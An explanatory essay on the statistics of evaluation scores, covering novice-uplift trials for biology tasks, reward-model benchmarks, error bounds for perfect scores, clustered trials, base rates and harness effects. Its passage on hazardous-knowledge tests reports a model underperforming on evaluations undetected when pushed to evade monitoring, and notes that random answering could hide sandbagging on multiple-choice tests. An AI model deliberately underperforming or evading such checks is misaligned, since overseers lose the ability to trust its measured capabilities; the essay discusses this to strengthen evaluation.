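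But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it can't show that models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if access to a model had doubled the odds of success.

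Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models completed 21 of them at a higher rate. Recording only whether people finished the whole task would have hidden this progress, much as marking a six-statement question only right or wrong hides how close an answer came. A statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

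Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests might overstate the help a novice gets because experts write the questions, with the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

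The trial differs from real misuse because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were partly separate. The models in the trial also date from mid-2025. Today's models may help more, and people have had more practice using them. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests did not translate directly into laboratory performance in 2025, but developers can't use it to determine how much a current model would help.

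A cheaper design gives novices the written tests themselves, which separates the difficulty of using a model from that of laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took several tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with or without models. For one long task, the researchers gave participants the published paper it was based on. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measurable uplift, since people without a model no longer had to find the key source themselves. Making a test easier can hide a model's contribution in this way.

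### Reward models and model judges

Safety also depends on models that grade other models. A *reward model* takes a request and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer's quality. During training, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. If the reward model rates a harmful or false answer highly, the language model learns to give more answers like it. A *model judge* is a general language model that a researcher instructs to grade or compare answers.

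*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on requests that each come with a better answer and a worse one. The reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher, so chance accuracy is 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists 2,985 such requests, including some that a model should refuse and some that it should not. An easy format makes a reward model look more reliable than it is, and a developer may then trust it to train other models.

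RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Apart from about a hundred that deal with ties, each has one good answer and three worse ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. But they also used new requests from people instead of taking them from existing tests, and aimed to make the material harder, so the 20-point drop reflects both the change in format and the change in material.

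A calculation can roughly separate the effect of test format from the effect of the choice of candidates. If a reward model either identifies the best answer or guesses at random, the standard correction for guessing predicts its accuracy with four answers from its accuracy with two. If it instead gives each answer a noisy score, the prediction comes from a model that assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

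| Score with two answers | Predicted with four, if it knows or guesses | Predicted with four, bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 78% |
| 80% | 70% | 61% |

For a reward model that scores 90% on pairs, the extra wrong answers would explain between 5 and 12 points of a 20-point drop, and harder material would explain the other 8 to 15. For a model that scores 80%, the extra wrong answers could explain nearly all of that drop. The bell-curve figures are probably closer, because reward models score every answer on a scale. But those figures are calculated as if the three wrong answers were equally bad and their scores were independent.

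Researchers can use existing data to check how much of the score gap between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 comes from the test format. They can pair each good answer in RewardBench 2 with each of its three wrong ones and count how often the good one scores higher. Chance on this test is 50%, as in the original RewardBench, so any remaining gap must come from the material.

A test with two or four candidates may not match how a reward model is used. Developers sometimes have a language model write many answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Under the bell-curve model, a reward model that is right 90% of the time on pairs would pick the one good answer among sixteen only about 53% of the time. As with a bank's list of known fraudsters, the test should include as many candidates as the system will compare in use.

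A better test should also predict what happens after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers trained language models with them. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with performance in later use, though the improvement may come more from the new requests than from the number of answers.

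Scores for reward models and model judges are not directly comparable, even on the same cases. A reward model usually scores each answer separately. In *Beyond Rubrics*, judges saw all four answers together, in random order, and chose the best. Because they could compare answers, they may do worse when they have to accept or reject a single one.

### When failing an easy test is reassuring

Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge are easy, but they are arguably good enough for ruling a danger out. A model that can't recognise the right answer in a list of four is unlikely to produce it unaided, let alone guide a novice through the work. Such tests are also cheap, and developers can save expensive laboratory trials for the models that pass.

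Failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as long as a model with the ability would almost certainly pass. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability. A model with the ability passes 98% of the time, and one without it passes 60% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model has the ability only from 50% to 62%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%.

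Suppose that a dangerous model fails the test 30% of the time for reasons unrelated to its ability. If a model fails, there is still a 43% probability that it is dangerous, so the test does little to rule out danger.

A model may score poorly because it cannot use the format. It may favour one letter regardless of the options, or refuse to answer. OpenAI notes that models refused some questions on its tacit-knowledge test, and a refusal is weak evidence of what a model knows. To check whether their filtered model was simply bad at multiple choice, O'Brien and colleagues trained it on almost 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Its score on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions rose by only 2 points, as did the unfiltered model's, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

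A safeguard can also hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, extra training that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen topic. These models did even worse on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on filtered data, which would make them look safer. But much of the knowledge came back after further training on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats, so anyone who can retrain a model could undo circuit breaking by accident. The filtered models' scores did not change.

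The filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A model that fails a test without documents could therefore still be dangerous if it can search the web, although a person with the same search tool might find the passage without the model's help.

The hardest case is a model that deliberately does badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests where the company pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra was able to underperform on evaluations without being detected. This shows that the model can sandbag under pressure, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a low score from such a model reflects its best effort.

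Multiple-choice tests have an advantage over written answers in detecting deliberate underperformance. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25% on 868 four-option questions, give or take 3 points, so a score of 15% would suggest that the model is identifying the right answers and avoiding them. With written answers, a model that lacks the knowledge and one that conceals all of it can both score zero. However, a model could avoid detection on a multiple-choice test by picking options at random, and a model that is answering as well as it can may fall below chance if the designers have removed the questions it tends to guess correctly.

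Before relying on a failed test, a developer should try to make the model pass it. That means training it on the format, testing a version that doesn't refuse, giving it the documents and tools a misuser would have, and retraining it briefly on related material to see whether its score jumps. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

Passing an easy test of good behaviour is weak evidence that a model will behave well under harder conditions. For example, a model that fails an easy test of honesty has a problem, but one that passes may still be dishonest when it isn't given the true answer to choose from.

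## Report a score and check someone else's

Chance affects the score on any test, and readers need to know by how much. People are most likely to forget this when the score is perfect.

### No errors does not mean an error rate of zero

If a system's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, it will get through n trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

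p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in 200 trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. A system that errs 1.5% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one such test out of twenty. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If the system makes one error, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two errors it becomes 6.3.

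PCAST wants expert witnesses to give juries this bound instead of an error rate of zero. It calculates a bound of 3.0% for no errors in 100 trials and 26% for no errors in ten. The shortcut 3/n gives 30% for ten trials, so it is too rough for very small tests. Other accepted methods give bounds from 1.9% to 3.2% for 100 trials, so a tester should name the method used.

Many AI researchers put an error bar of 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) on either side of the observed accuracy a, but this bar wrongly shrinks to nothing when a is 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, these supposedly 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one.

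The bound also assumes that the tester ran only one test and reported it. If a developer tries twenty versions of a system, each with a true error rate of 1.5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will complete its own 200 trials without an error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for every comparison in a study, including those the user might prefer to leave out.

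The formula can't be applied to casework because errors there may go unnoticed, as in the voice examiners' records. PCAST cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, based on known mistakes. The bureau's own controlled studies suggest a rate of about one in several hundred.

### Trials that share a speaker or a question

If a system can't handle one man's accent, it will probably get most of his recordings wrong, so testing it on 20 of them reveals little more than testing it on two or three. Trials that share an examiner or a question template have the same weakness.

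*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, cites the standard correction from survey research. The tester divides the number of trials by the *design effect*,

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of trials per speaker and ρ is the correlation between results for the same speaker. For 200 trials without an error, 20 from each of ten speakers, the correction gives roughly these bounds:

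| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 69 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 26% |

If a test has no errors, the tester can't tell which row applies, because estimating ρ requires some results that differ. The tester has to use a value of ρ from an earlier test, or assume the worst case and count speakers instead of trials.

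The loss can be large in AI benchmarks too. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. By the same reasoning, the 670 atmospheric-science problems, which came from 67 templates, could give as little precision as 67 independent ones.

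Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't count as asking more questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question six times instead of once cuts the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Different trials in a forensic study can share both a gun and an examiner, and results vary with each. In the FBI and Ames study, according to Cuellar and colleagues, examiners correctly eliminated from 26% to 86% of non-matching cartridge cases, depending on which of 27 pistols of the same model the researchers had used. In the earlier Ames study, five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. These five were wrong in about 40% of their roughly 50 non-matching comparisons, while the other 213 examiners were wrong in about 0.1% of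 theirs, giving an overall average of 1%.

Shared items also limit how much a second opinion can reduce errors. *PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study* (2016) calculates that if a second examiner checks every match and the two err independently, the false-positive rate of 1.52% among definite answers falls to 0.023%. But both examiners look at the same cartridge cases, and if one misjudges a pair, the other may well misjudge it too.

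When a test has produced some errors, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by redrawing whole speakers or passages at random and recalculating the error rate thousands of times. Wu and Kacker (2024), in *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence*, use a version of this method because speaker recognition tests nearly always reuse the same people. The method can't estimate the uncertainty of a perfect score, because every redrawn sample is perfect too. Formulas that adjust for groups tend to understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

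### What a declared match is worth

Even with an exact error rate, a user can't tell how far to trust a match. A system might find 95% of true matches and falsely match 0.5% of other people. If investigators run 100 searches, each against 1,000 people including the one they want, the system finds 95 of the 100 people sought but also falsely matches about 500 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its roughly 595 matches, or 16%, are right.

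PCAST gives a general formula for this share:

B / (B + O),

where B is the hit rate divided by the false-match rate, here 0.95/0.005 = 190, and O is the odds against a match before the comparison, here 999 to 1. The same system looks very different when true matches are more common:

| True sources among those compared | Declared matches that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 95.5% |
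| 1 in 100 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

The first row corresponds to a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. A buyer who expects the same 99.5% reliability in searches of 1,000 people will wrongly trust five of every six matches.

An error rate of zero is even more misleading in this formula, because it makes every match count as right. If the zero came from 200 independent trials, the false-match rate could be 1.5%, and then only 6% of matches in the 1,000-person searches would be right. Getting 90% of them right would require a false-match rate of about 0.01%, and it would take more than 28,000 error-free trials to show a rate that low.

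People disagree about how to set the odds and who should do it. PCAST reports that, for a match found by searching a database of 100,000 people, some statisticians would set the odds at 100,000 to 1, while others would work them out from the other facts of the case. Some commentators would rather give a jury only the measured error rates and let it weigh them against the other evidence. This seems right for an expert witness, who has no special knowledge of the other evidence. A bank, however, may know roughly how many of its callers are fraudsters, and can do the calculation itself.

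### Measuring a format effect

Correcting a score for guessing does not remove a format effect, because the corrected score still includes answers that a model got by eliminating options or picking the option closest to its own result. To measure the effect, a tester has to give the same test-taker the same items in two formats.

Here are invented results for a model that answered 200 questions once with four options and once without:

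| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 110 | 60 |
| Wrong with options | 10 | 20 |

The model scores 85% with options and 60% without. Correcting the 85% for blind guessing gives 80%, which still overstates the model's unaided accuracy by 20 points.

The format effect is 25 points. The options changed the result on 70 of the 200 questions, or 35%, so the standard error of the effect is √((0.35 − 0.25²)/200), or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 32. Miller recommends this question-by-question calculation for comparing two models, and it works equally well for comparing two formats. Treating the scores as if they came from different questions would raise the standard error to 4.3 points.

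Some of the 70 changes may not be caused by the options, because a model can answer differently when given the same question twice. Running one format twice shows how often that happens. The tester should also grade the written answers under both a strict and a lenient rule, and ask someone who hasn't seen the model's answers to check the answer key. Removing questions with doubtful keys halved the gap for one model in the atmospheric-science experiment.

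A model can take both versions of an item in separate sessions, with no memory carried over from the first. Human examiners may remember the item, so half of them should see it in one format and half in the other, with the formats swapped for the next item.

### The harness around a model

A score can also depend on conditions outside the questions. When a language model has to act over many steps, a program called a *harness* gives it each new observation, carries out its chosen actions, and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to it.

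ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out, and scores them by how efficiently they play compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for that model from September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories.

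The headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's results include these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so a report needs to state both the harness and the effort level.

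OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features switched on (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

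OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a single minimal interface lets it compare models from different companies. Someone building a product with OpenAI's tools will learn more from the adapter score, while someone choosing between companies needs results from a common harness or from each company's own harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

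### A reporting form

Consistent practices for AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance. A tester can already give readers most of what they need in ten lines:

| Line | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | The decision the score should support |
| 2. Candidates | Where they came from, how many there were, and how similar |
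| 3. Right answer | Whether it was always present, or in what share of trials |
| 4. Knowledge | What the test-taker knew about the number and share of matches |
| 5. Comparison | Whether the test-taker judged items singly or together, in what order, and could go back |
| 6. Undecided answers | Whether the test allowed them, and how the tester counted them |
| 7. Scores without skill | The chance level, and the score with the question or the voice removed |
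| 8. Answers | The number of each answer, with separate rows for right candidate present and absent |
| 9. Interval | The bound or interval, the method, and the number of speakers, examiners or templates |
| 10. Conditions | Recordings and equipment, or model version, settings and harness; who ran the test, and how many versions they tried |

### Auditing a perfect score

An invented vendor advertises "no errors in 200 trials among ten enrolled speakers", meaning that its system has stored recordings of ten people. If the trials were independent, the error rate could be as high as 1.5%. The missing facts could move that figure as follows:

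| Line | What the claim leaves out | Which way it could move the 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Whether buyers will tell ten colleagues apart or look for fraudsters among callers | Little change for the colleagues, up for the fraudsters |
| 2. Candidates | How the vendor chose the ten speakers | Up if real users sound more alike or are more numerous, down if the vendor picked unusually similar voices |
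| 3. Right answer | Whether any recording came from a stranger | Up. If none did, the test sets no limit on how often the system gives a stranger one of the ten names |
| 4. Knowledge | Whether the system could use the fact that each speaker had 20 recordings | Up, since it won't have such information in use |
| 5. Comparison | Whether the system sorted all 200 recordings together | Up if it did and buyers will have one recording at a time |
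| 6. Undecided answers | How many recordings the system declined to identify | Up. If it declined 150, the other 50 allow an error rate of 5.8% |
| 7. Scores without skill | Whether the system could recognise a speaker's microphone or background noise with the speech cut out | Up if it could. Luck is not a worry, because guessing among ten names would produce about 180 errors |
| 8. Answers | How many trials had no match | Up. If only ten did, the rate of false identifications could be 26% |
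| 9. Interval | How many recordings each speaker supplied, and how strongly their results were correlated | Up, to 4.3% with 20 recordings each and a correlation of 0.1, or 26% if each speaker counts once |
| 10. Conditions | When and how the vendor made the recordings, and how many versions it tried | Up if it recorded everyone in one session or reported its best version, down if buyers will have clearer recordings |

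Most of the missing facts would push the figure up. A vendor that had made its test unusually hard would probably have mentioned it.

The word "trials" is also ambiguous. If the vendor asked whether pairs of recordings matched, and no pair did, a system that rejected every pair would have made no errors.

A buyer who gets all ten lines filled in should still ask for results from other groups of speakers, since the vendor has tested only one. *Comparing Functional Connectivity Matrices*, a study that identifies people from brain scans, points out that a system may mistake B for A only because A happens to be in the set.

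If the vendor had used 20 recordings from each speaker, all from one session, and no strangers, it could defend the narrower claim that the system named the right person every time when choosing among these ten. With only ten speakers tested, the system could still get the voices of up to 26% of people wrong. A buyer who wants to label the speakers in recorded meetings might find that good enough for a trial run, but a bank would need a new test that includes strangers.
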